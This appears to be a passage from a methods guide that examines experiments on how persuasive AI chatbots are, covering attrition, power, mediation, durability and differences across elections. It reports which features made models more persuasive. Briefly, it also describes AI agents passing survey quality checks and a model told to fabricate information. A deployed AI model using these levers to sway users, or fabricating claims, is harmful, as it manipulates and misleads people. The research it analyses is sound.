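The AI was also more persuasive than laypeople, and no individual human persuader did better than it did. In the third study, the last two rows add up to an effect of about 12.8 points for the AI, and the canvassers' effect was a little over half that.

The AI and the elite debaters differed in several ways. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The experiment shows that getting the AI instead of a debater made a difference of six points. Further evidence is needed to identify which feature of the AI was responsible, although the researchers suspect it was the amount of information.

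### People who leave

Random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start. Uneven dropout, or attrition, can make them differ by the final questions, for example if talking to the AI leads the least receptive participants to quit.

In Hackenburg's studies, between 3.5% and 5.0% of persuadees paired with a partner gave no usable final answer. The rate was about the same for every type of partner in Studies 3 and 4. In Studies 1 and 2, fewer people left the AI and control groups than the human groups, a difference that chance would not easily explain.

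Lee (2005) offers a way to work out how much this problem could bias the result. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* examines whether an American job training programme raised wages. The problem there has the same structure, because researchers can only observe the wages of people with jobs, and training may affect who gets a job.

Suppose 10 people talk to the AI and 10 to a human. All 10 in the AI group finish, and their attitudes move by 0, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 20 and 30 points, an average of 12. Only 8 in the human group finish, and their attitudes move by an average of 6 points. The simple difference between the two averages is 6 points.

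Assume that anyone who would finish with a human would also finish with the AI. Then the AI group contains about eight people who would have finished with either partner, plus two who would have left a human. The two extra people make the comparison unfair, but we can't tell who they are. So we try the extremes:

1. If the extra people are the two who moved most, we remove the 20 and the 30. The other eight moved by an average of 8.75 points, so the difference is 2.75.
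2. If they are the two who moved least, we remove the 0 and the 4. The others moved by an average of 14.5 points, so the difference is 8.5.

The true effect for people who would finish with either partner is therefore between 2.75 and 8.5 points, ignoring the sampling error in such small groups. Both of these limits, called Lee bounds, are above zero, so uneven attrition alone can't explain the AI's lead in this example. Hackenburg's team calculated Lee bounds for the difference between AI and human persuaders, and both bounds were also above zero.

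That is not surprising when attrition is as low as in these studies. If 97% of one group finish and 93% of the other, the researcher removes about 4% of the first group (0.04/0.97). If the answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, removing the top 4% lowers the average by only about 2.3 points, which would erase a two-point lead but not a six-point one.

The bounds assume that changing the conversation partner never makes some people more likely to leave and others more likely to stay. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) states this condition formally as monotonicity. The assumption could easily fail in a persuasion study, because one person may give up on a human who takes 90 seconds to reply, while another gives up on an AI that sends 300 words at a time. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that the assumption is sometimes doubtful and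 proposes a weaker version.

Attrition can bias the comparison even when both groups lose the same share of participants. If 5% of the human group leave because they are impatient and 5% of the AI group leave because they are angry, the people who remain in the two groups are no longer comparable. Researchers should therefore also compare the starting attitudes of those who left each group.

In a small study, a statistical test can miss a worrying difference in dropout between groups. In the second experiment on AI literacy warnings, 7.9% of the people who saw no warning dropped out after assignment, compared with 11.6% of those who saw the most specific warning. The difference was not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.064). Orchinik and Rand repeated their main analysis without the people assigned to the most specific warning and got almost the same result, which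 is more reassuring than the test alone.

Live matching can also cause participants to be lost from the experiment. Persuadees assigned to a human needed one to be free, so they waited longer and were less likely to get a partner. If only patient people stayed, the human group would be unusually patient. Hackenburg and colleagues report that neither the missed matches nor the longer wait changed the AI's advantage.

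### People who don't have the conversation

Some people stay in the study but don't do what their group is supposed to do, which is called non-compliance. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to discuss a policy with a persuasive chatbot, but 800 write to it and 200 skip to the final questions. Across all 1,000, the average attitude score is four points higher than in the control group.

Those four points are the effect of assignment, often called the intention-to-treat effect. It includes the 200 people who never chatted, so the two groups stay as they were randomly assigned. Dropping those 200 and comparing the remaining 800 with the full control group would be a mistake, because people who choose to chat may be more open to persuasion.

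We can better estimate the effect on those who converse by assuming that being in the chatbot group had no effect on the 200 who skipped the chat. The whole four points must then come from the 800 who chatted, so their average effect is 4/0.8 = 5 points.

Non-compliance can happen in the control group too. Suppose 10% of its members discuss the same policy with ChatGPT, and that these conversations are as persuasive as those with the researchers' chatbot. Assignment then raises the share of people who have a conversation by only 70 percentage points, from 10% to 80%. The effect of a conversation is 4/0.7, or about 5.7 points, for people who converse only when the study assigns them to.

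A campaign that wants to know what happens when it sends out invitations needs the effect of assignment, while a developer testing a model may care more about the effect of a conversation. The guidelines for AI trials recommend reporting the effect of assignment as the main result and the effect of a conversation as a secondary check, with usage logs to record what each participant did.

Hackenburg's team excluded people who left before the conversation began, so its estimates apply to people who started one. Some of them stopped after two turns and others went on for ten. Comparing these groups would not show whether longer conversations persuade more, because people choose when to stop, and someone who finds the arguments convincing may stay longer. Researchers would have to assign conversation length at random to find out.

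Human persuaders could also have invalidated the comparison by pasting in replies from ChatGPT, because the experiment would then have compared one AI with another. The team disabled copying and pasting for everyone, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. This made the experiment somewhat less realistic, because a professional who writes to voters would normally be able to paste in prepared answers.

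### Eager and returning participants

After a partner has spent 14 minutes arguing for a policy, most people can guess what the study is about. Some may then move the slider a little to be helpful, without having changed their minds, which psychologists call a demand effect. This could inflate the difference between the AI group and the control group, whose neutral chat gives no hint about which answer would please the researchers.

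Persuadees' desire to please the researchers is less of a problem when comparing the AI with human persuaders. Both push in the same direction, so a persuadee who wants to please has the same reason to move with either. The team also didn't tell persuadees which partner was an AI. Some surely guessed, but to favour the AI in order to please the researchers, they would also have had to guess that the researchers wanted it to win.

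Researchers can check for demand effects by using an outcome that requires participants to give something up, as the fourth study did by letting people donate from their own bonus. They can also ask again in a separate survey, when participants have less reason to be polite. Hackenburg's team did this months later and found that a small part of the AI's effect remained. The original effect is therefore unlikely to have been all politeness, but the part that disappeared could have been either politeness or real persuasion that faded. A more direct test is to tell a random half of participants which result the researchers expect. If their answers shift towards that result, the size of the shift gives a rough idea of how large demand effects are.

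People could take part in several sessions of the attitude studies, so the 18,978 conversations came from 6,923 persuadees, or about 2.7 each. We learn less about people in general from ten conversations with one person than from ten conversations with ten people, so an analysis that treated each conversation as coming from a different person could produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. The regression avoids this by including a term for each persuadee. It also includes a term for each persuader, since 56 elite debaters accounted for 1,030 conversations and some of them may have been better than others.

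Experience can also change how people respond. By the third session, a persuadee may recognise an AI's style or be tired of being argued with. The software assigned a new partner at random each time, which keeps the comparison fair, but the result might describe only experienced participants. However, the AI still had an advantage when only first sessions were counted.

### Survey answers written by AI

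Researchers who run these experiments assume that the participants are people. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completed surveys and passed the standard quality checks. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human.

If such agents joined a persuasion experiment, random assignment would spread them evenly between the groups, so the comparison would still be fair. But the average effect would no longer describe people alone. Suppose a conversation moves humans by 10 points and agreeable agents by 40, and 5% of the participants are agents. The average effect would be 11.5 points. If the agents instead ignored the conversation and repeated their first answer, it would be 9.5.

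How common this is depends on what one counts. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when given the link, and agents that maintain their own accounts on a survey platform. They argue that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey. To keep an account on Prolific, an agent would also need a believable history and a way past the platform's checks for suspicious behaviour. One of the five is employed by Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound.

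In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans in July and August 2025 and checked their answers to open questions for signs of chatbot use, such as pasted text. Under 10% of participants on Prolific appeared to have used a chatbot, compared with over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site where people do small paid tasks. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used one, and each group contained only about 50 people, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to classification errors.

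The evidence on fully automated answers is also more encouraging for Prolific. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study of 13 survey companies. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies as probably not written by a human, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from the other, Mechanical Turk. The detection tool had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But Prolific built the tool and paid for the study, and Westwood objected that outsiders can't test the tool. The lead author, Prolific's Andrew Gordon, also thought the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts, because real chatbots did much better on the same questions.

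These figures don't measure how many agents took part in Hackenburg's studies, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026, but they suggest that the choice of platform matters a lot and that a few agents on Prolific would not account for a difference of 14 points. If 1% of participants were agents, they would add only about one point to the average even if each moved by the full 100 points.

Chatbots can now pass ordinary attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree". Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that software for detecting AI text easily caught simple uses of a chatbot, but did little better than chance when an agent kept up a consistent persona throughout the survey. Those agents still behaved differently from people across a whole questionnaire, and combining several of these differences worked better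 than the best text detector.

It therefore makes sense to record how people answer as well as what they write. Xu and Malkin recommend logging keystrokes, asking participants directly about AI use, and adding instructions aimed at AI agents. Some agents identified themselves or refused to answer. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of pilot participants copied or pasted something on the one page it tracked, which had an open question. That figure is an upper limit on chatbot use, since people also copy text for innocent reasons.

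Blocking copy and paste removes the easiest way to submit a chatbot's answer, but a determined participant can retype the answer, and an AI agent can type its own. Xu and Malkin found that the block reduced chatbot use on Mechanical Turk but also lowered data quality.

### How many people it takes

A study can avoid all these problems and still be too small. The number of people it needs depends on how much their answers vary and on the smallest effect it should be able to detect. For two groups of equal size, a common rule is:

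*n* per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation)² / (effect)²

The 16 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), and they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. Meeting both requires an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The standard error of a difference between two groups is the standard deviation × √(2/*n*). Setting the effect equal to 2.8 times that and solving for *n* gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8² = 15.7, which people round to 16.

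Suppose final attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points and researchers want to detect a difference of two points. They need 16 × 25²/2² = 2,500 people in each group. To detect a difference of one point, they would need 10,000 per group, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample. A difference of six points would require about 280 per group.

Asking three questions about people's attitudes before the conversation can greatly reduce the number of participants a study needs. Most of the variation in final attitudes exists before anyone starts chatting, since some people already like the policy and others hate it. If starting and final attitudes have a correlation of 0.8, the starting attitude accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variance in final attitudes. Adjusting for it leaves only 36% to obscure the effect, so the study needs 2,500 × 0.36 = 900 people per group instead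 of 2,500.

Other choices push the number back up:

- If only half of the people in the chatbot group have the conversation, the effect of assignment is half as large, and the study needs four times as many people.
- The guidelines for AI trials suggest accepting a false-alarm risk of only 0.5% for new claims about AI. That raises the 900 to about 1,500, although the guidelines allow a looser threshold for replications and very large preregistered studies.
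- Testing whether an effect differs between two kinds of people, such as decided and undecided voters, takes roughly four times the sample needed for the main effect, according to the same guidelines.

Hackenburg's team did not do a calculation like this in advance. It recruited as many people as its budget, its schedule and Prolific allowed, and aimed for about 1,000 conversations for each type of human persuader. In the published results, the confidence interval for the AI's lead over the canvassers extends 1.6 points either side of the estimate, which implies a standard error of about 0.8. The study could therefore reliably detect a lead of about 2.3 points, far less than the 5.9 it found. It would probably have missed a real lead of one point.

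### Which people, models, prompts and issues

The third study supports roughly this claim: among Prolific participants who discussed one of ten British policy positions in a text chat, having an AI partner instead of a professional canvasser raised agreement with the position by an average of 5.9 points immediately afterwards. The checks for attrition and repeated participation make this causal claim fairly secure, but it is limited to these participants, these policy positions, text chat, the comparison with professional canvassers, and agreement measured immediately after the conversation.

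The participants had volunteered for a paid study, many of them more than once. The AI's advantage appeared in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, which suggests that it holds across groups such as the young and the old. But everyone in those subgroups had agreed to take part, so the results can't show how people who would refuse such a conversation might respond.

The AI persuaders across the four studies were particular versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. In the attitude studies, the team told them to persuade by providing information, a strategy that had worked well in earlier research. Someone who asks the same model a neutral question about a policy gets a different treatment, so the 13.9-point estimate doesn't apply to them. The estimate also doesn't automatically apply to policies other than the ten tested, or to a choice between candidates, where party loyalty may matter more.

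The human side of the comparison has limits too. The debaters and canvassers were strangers to the people they wrote to, whereas much everyday persuasion happens between friends, or between doctors and patients. They also had to type, and the study did not test spoken conversation, where a canvasser who was less persuasive than the AI in a text chat might do better than it.

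## What the experiments measure, and claims about why AI persuades

The AI outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points on attitudes measured immediately after a chat, so a charity can't tell from this result how many people would donate. Claims about other outcomes, or about which feature of the AI's messages persuaded people, need separate evidence.

### Signing a petition

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and three colleagues measured what people did as well as what they thought. They ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. Software randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the welfare of pigs. Participants then chatted for about seven minutes with an AI that either urged them to sign or discussed a neutral topic.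 The researchers counted people as having signed only if they opened a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and clicked a button.

The persuasive chat raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also led people to give the organisation about 8 pence more of their study bonus.

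The rise from 12.8 to 19.7 doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in six months, because the newer models weren't the only change in the second experiment. It also used new prompts designed to get people to act, and two of the eight petitions were new. Both experiments included a prompt that told the AI to give facts about the issue. That prompt's effect on signing also rose, from about 12 points to 16, so the new prompts probably don't account for the whole increase.

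### Do attitudes predict signatures?

Participants also rated their support for the petition before and after the chat, so the researchers could test whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also gained the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions (five models, each with three kinds of prompt), and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. The second had eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. The researchers concluded that findings about attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour.

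A correlation near zero here would mean that knowing which version is better at changing attitudes doesn't help predict which one gets more signatures. It would not mean that attitudes and signing are unrelated, since the persuasive chats raised both on average.

Fifteen points are too few to establish even that. To find a 95% confidence interval for a correlation *r* based on *n* points, statisticians usually convert it to

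*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). For *r* = 0.05 and *n* = 15, *z* is 0.05 and its standard error is 0.29, so the interval for *z* runs from −0.52 to 0.62. Converting back gives correlations from −0.47 to 0.55. For the eight strategies, the interval is −0.60 to 0.79. Pooling the two experiments narrows it to about −0.37 to 0.51. A correlation of 0.5 would make attitudes a useful, if imperfect, guide to behaviour, and these results don't rule it out.

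The points are also uncertain. The first experiment had about 6,400 people across 15 versions, or roughly 430 per version. If a third of people signed, the standard error of each version's signing rate would be about 2.3 percentage points, and the real differences between versions may be no larger than that. Such noise pulls a correlation towards zero. If half the variation in each set of estimates were noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as about 0.3.

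The researchers assigned prompts at random, so comparing prompts gives better evidence for their conclusion. In the first experiment, the prompt that asked for facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other prompts, but the two had almost the same effect on signing (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, which tested a preregistered prediction of this pattern, the facts prompt was again among the best at changing attitudes but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies increased it the most, by 23.7 points. So the best prompt for changing attitudes need not be the best for getting people to act. The experiments support this claim much better than the broader claim that attitudes don't predict behaviour.

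One plausible reason is that the chats changed attitudes mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Somebody who has opposed nuclear weapons for 30 years has little room to become more opposed, but may never have been asked to sign anything. The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, and checked that it wasn't simply due to supporters starting near the top of the scale. If the pattern holds up, a campaign that wants to mobilise its own supporters could learn very little from studies of attitudes.

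### Giving away a £1 bonus

The fourth study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured donations. Each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with an AI, a professional canvasser, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

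Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers because it increased giving by 21.3 pence over the neutral chat, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers. This ratio is much less certain than the 14.7 pence difference, because the neutral group had only 341 people and the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the AI stayed 14.7 pence ahead, it would be about 11 times as effective at the bottom of that range and about twice as effective at the top. The ratio also compares increases, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the AI raised three times as much money. If people gave 30 pence after the neutral chat, they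 would give 51.3 pence after talking to the AI, which is 1.4 times the 36.6 pence they would give after talking to a canvasser.

The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 pence higher. Only the first comparison is fully randomised, because the AI's donors include some people who would have given a canvasser nothing. As with uneven dropout, the 12.9 pence difference could therefore understate or overstate the AI's effect on gifts from people who would have donated either way.

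The outcome was real money, but only a small sum that participants had just received. Persuading someone to set up a monthly payment from their own bank account may be much harder, whether an AI or a canvasser does the persuading.

### What is left after a few months

In September 2026, Hackenburg's team invited the participants in all four studies to a follow-up survey. In the three attitude studies, 2,782 people (about 69% of participants) answered the same questions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after these conversations to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

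The AI therefore kept about 14% of its effect and the humans 5%. This is weak evidence that AI persuasion fades more slowly, because the interval for the humans extends to 1.9 points, about a quarter of their original effect. Participants returned at similar rates after talking to an AI or a human, and the AI's lead remained when the team checked for uneven dropout. The team had not preregistered the follow-up.

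People from the donation study received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated. The AI's lead had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so up to about a third of the original lead could remain.

How much it matters whether persuasion lasts depends on the outcome. A donation or a petition signature still counts if the person later loses interest, but a candidate who wins someone over in January gains a vote only if that person still supports them on election day.

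Earlier studies followed up sooner and found that more of the effect remained. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on policy attitudes remained after one month. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the share at roughly a third for a *Nature* study of support for presidential candidates, published the same month. The initial effects in the *Nature* study were smaller. Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, and a third of that is little more than one point.

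These figures suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of the effect survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months and about 0.01% after ten, far less than the 14% that Hackenburg's team found. But the studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough. Surveying the same people after a week, a month and six months would show much more clearly how persuasion fades.

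Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer than changes in opinions about policies. An earlier study, *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), followed people for two months and found that their belief in conspiracy theories was still lower. A conversation about a conspiracy theory can give someone a specific reason to reject it, such as a document that contradicts it. Afterwards, that person may also face less pressure to change their mind back than a voter does in the middle of a campaign.

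Some studies report no fading, but over much shorter periods. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found an effect of 0.187 on a measure of intellectual humility, both immediately and after 14 days. The interval for the change runs from −0.092 to 0.091, so the effect could have shrunk by almost half without the study detecting it.

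Studies of moral judgement have even less data. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found an effect after two weeks, but the comparison included only about 45 people and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), with two outliers removed. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested two chatbots with different moral outlooks, with about 60 people per chatbot. After two weeks, the effect had partly faded for one chatbot and showed no clear fading for the other. This test compared people's answers with their own earlier ones, and answers can change for reasons other than the chatbot.

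### The levers of persuasion

The *Science* study is the largest attempt so far to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. Its 76,977 British participants talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The team varied several things at once, but it did not randomise everything that it reported on:

| Factor | Change in persuasive effect | What the team randomised |
|---|---|---|
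| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | +3.6 points, on top of 6.9 | Conversation or message |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points, on top of 8.3 | The prompt |
| A reward model that picks each reply (open models) | +2.3 points, on top of 7.3 | Reward model or none |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 points, on top of 8.5 | Information or none |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 points | Which model people talked to |
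| One more checkable claim in the conversation | +0.3 points | The prompt |

The first four rows are causal findings about what the team assigned. The reward model, for example, was a second AI that predicted how much each reply would change the participant's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This helped smaller open models considerably but added only about 0.6 points to the commercial models, which were already more persuasive.

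The row on computing power is different because the team could not take one model and change only the computing power behind it. Larger models also differ in their training data and in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. Post-training is therefore a confounder, even though the team assigned people to models at random. The random assignment does support a causal finding that one version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older version.

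The team partly addressed this problem by giving a set of open models the same post-training. Among these models, ten times more computing power was associated with an extra 1.8 points. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the figure was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. It is reasonable to think that size helps, but a forecast for the next generation of commercial models would be unreliable.

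The last row shows the best-known finding, that prompts that produced more fact-checkable claims were also more persuasive. The correlation was 0.77, with a very wide interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the claims in about 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. They calculated the correlation from averages for each prompt because they had assigned the prompts at random. This is better than comparing individual conversations, but it still doesn't show that the claims caused the persuasion.

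Suppose an experiment randomly assigns people to talk to an AI given one of three prompts. The prompts lead the AI to write 500, 1,000 and 1,500 words, containing 5, 10 and 15 claims, and the conversations shift people's attitudes by 4, 8 and 12 points. The correlation between claims and persuasion is 1, but the claims may have no effect, because the same numbers would appear if people were simply impressed by long answers. Random assignment can establish that the prompts changed both the number of claims and people's attitudes, but not that the claims changed the attitudes.

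*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that asking a model for different persuasive styles produces substantial differences in the length of its answers. A prompt is a bundled treatment, meaning it changes several things together and an experiment measures their combined effect.

A similar problem affects the finding that more persuasive chatbots were less accurate. The information prompt reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for one version of GPT-4o and made it more persuasive. To test whether false claims themselves persuade, the team told one model to make up information. It became no more persuasive, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test would probably have missed any effect that false claims had.

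### Why a limit on speed and length doesn't isolate claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has both kinds of evidence about claims. The first is a correlation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship is very strong, but the groups also differed in many other ways, as champion debaters and randomly chosen members of the public do.

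The researchers also tested whether the number of claims could explain the AI's lead over humans. When they added it to their regression, the lead fell to 0.9 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. This is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator. Here the treatment is having an AI partner, the mediator is the number of claims, and the outcome is the final attitude.

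Nobody assigned the number of claims, and the people being persuaded partly determine it. A curious person may ask for evidence, receive ten more claims, and also change their mind more easily than others would have. The regression's estimate of the claims' effect would then partly reflect the person's curiosity.

There is some evidence that the number of claims matters more to persuasion than length. When the researchers put both in the same regression, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words. This evidence is stronger than it seems, because words are easy to count exactly, while errors in counting claims would tend to weaken their measured association with persuasion.

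The second kind of evidence comes from an experiment. The team randomly assigned some people to an AI that had to write at about the same length and speed as the debaters. Telling the models how long to be worked poorly, since some kept writing too much and others too little, so the researchers adjusted the target every day:

target = (*E* − *p* × *M*)/(1 − *p*)

*E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the conversations already collected. If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 61 after half of its conversations, the new target is (51 − 0.5 × 61)/0.5 = 41 words. Individual messages could still be long or short, but the average ended up close to the debaters'.

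The limit reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5). Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared entirely. The limit itself caused this drop, but it changed several things at once:

| | Ordinary AI | AI with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per message | 294 | 55 |
| Average wait for a reply | under 1 second | 92 seconds |
| Checkable claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 |

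Both kinds of conversation lasted about six and a half turns, but people read about 1,900 words from the ordinary AI and about 350 from the limited one. People who talked to the limited AI also spent around ten minutes waiting for replies. Either difference could have made the limited AI less persuasive. Waiting, for instance, might bore people or give them time to think of objections.

The effect of claims alone could be larger than 4.2 points. Participants rated the limited AI as more human, and if seeming human makes a persuader more effective, this would have offset some of the effect of losing claims.

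The estimate from the *Science* study doesn't fit very well either. If every claim added 0.3 points, losing 25 claims would reduce the effect by 7.5 points, almost twice the drop the limit caused. The models and issues differed, so the two numbers needn't match. The most likely explanation is probably that the thirtieth claim in a conversation adds less than the third, which would also be a good reason to use a logarithmic scale.

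Hackenburg's team argues that participants' ratings of the conversation support its explanation. Under the limit, ratings for the strength of the arguments and for how much people had learned fell by about 12 points, while enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7. But people gave these ratings after the conversation, and someone who has just been convinced is likely to think the arguments were strong. In the donation study, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had persuaded them. The researchers suggest that this may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

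### Taking the bundle apart

Researchers can find out which part of a treatment matters by removing one part at a time. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did this in *Just the Facts* with an AI that argues against conspiracy theories. In the first of their two experiments, Americans named a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some talked to the ordinary AI, which reduced their confidence by 10.9 points on average, and others talked to altered versions.

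One version of the AI had to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive. It wrote about half as many words as the ordinary AI and made about 18 claims instead of 26, but the researchers found no evidence that it was less effective. Its estimated effect was 2.7 points better, with an interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. Another version had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, and it reduced belief by only 3.8 points.

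These results suggest that some relevant evidence matters a great deal, but that adding a lot more may help less. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so a brief AI might still be slightly less persuasive. It also concerned conspiracy theories, where one good counterargument may be enough, and a debate about tax policy could work differently.

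Even the version without facts differed in more than one way. Unable to use evidence, the AI told many more stories and appealed more to empathy. This version's poor result could therefore be partly due to bad stories, although the lack of facts seems a much more likely explanation. Removing one kind of content usually means adding another, because the chatbot still has to write something.

A factorial design would be a better way to separate claims from speed, because it assigns every combination of the two. Suppose every message has 200 words, and the conversations produce these invented effects:

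| | Few claims | Many claims |
|---|---|---|
| Instant reply | 9 points | 12 points |
| Reply after 90 seconds | 8 points | 11 points |

Having many claims instead of few adds three points at either reply speed, and a slow reply subtracts one point regardless of which number of claims is used. Researchers could then repeat all four conditions with 50-word messages to measure the effect of length, though fitting many claims into so few words would be hard.

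This needn't require an enormous study, because every participant helps to measure both effects. Half get many claims and half get few, and half of each group waits for replies. By the earlier calculation, 900 people in each half are enough to detect a two-point difference, so 1,800 in total would be enough for both main effects. Testing whether the number of claims matters more when replies are slow would take several times as many.

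The researchers would have to count the claims afterwards to check that the AI had followed its instructions. They would also have to decide what else the AI should say when it makes few claims, since 150 words of explanation may persuade better than 150 words of small talk. Testing several kinds of filler would show whether the kind matters. Giving participants something to sign at the end would also make sense, because the information prompt that worked so well on attitudes was the worst of eight at getting signatures.

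## Why one study does not settle the size of the effect

A well-run experiment measures the effect for one set of people, issues, models and prompts. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports similar experiments run before three national elections, and shows how much the effect can change from one setting to another.

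Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100, then named the issue that mattered most to them and wrote their views on it. An AI that could search the internet then argued for one of the candidates, chosen at random, over three rounds of messages, and participants rated their preference again. In the United States, where 2,306 people took part before the 2024 presidential election, the AI moved supporters of the opposing candidate by 3.9 points when it argued for one candidate and 1.5 points when it argued for the other. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), before the 2025 elections, it moved supporters of the opposing candidate by about 10 points.

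None of these participants had a neutral chat, so the cleanest estimate compares people who talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the other's:

| Election | People behind the estimate | Difference between the two chatbots | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | 0.4 |
| Canada | 766 | 10.0 points | 1.3 |
| Poland | 523 | 9.9 points | 1.7 |

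This difference combines the effects of both chatbots and includes people who already supported the candidate they heard praised, so it is a coincidence that it also comes to about 10 in Canada and Poland. The samples there are smaller because the other participants talked to altered chatbots, such as one that avoided facts.

### Chance error and real differences

Two estimates can differ by chance, because the true effects differ, or for both reasons. The American and Canadian estimates are 7.2 points apart, and the standard error of that gap is √(0.44² + 1.29²), or about 1.4 points. The gap is therefore about five standard errors, which is almost impossible to explain by chance. Repeating the American experiment with 20,000 people would make the American estimate of 2.9 points more precise, but we would learn nothing more about the effect in Canada.

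Statisticians call real differences between studies heterogeneity. It is easy to see heterogeneity where there is only chance, as another result from the same experiments shows. Lin's team also asked people how likely they were to vote. These are the effects of talking to their own candidate's chatbot instead of the opponent's:

| Supporters of | Effect on stated likelihood of voting | 95% confidence interval |
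|---|---|---|
| Trump (United States) | 2.2 points | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| Harris (United States) | 2.1 points | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| Carney (Canada) | 0.5 points | −1.7 to 2.7 |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 1.6 points | −0.9 to 4.0 |
| Trzaskowski (Poland) | 4.4 points | 1.0 to 7.8 |
| Nawrocki (Poland) | −2.0 points | −6.1 to 2.0 |

Both Canadian intervals include 2 points, so the effect in Canada could be the same as in the United States. It would therefore be careless to conclude that chatbots mobilise both sides in the United States, neither in Canada and one in Poland.

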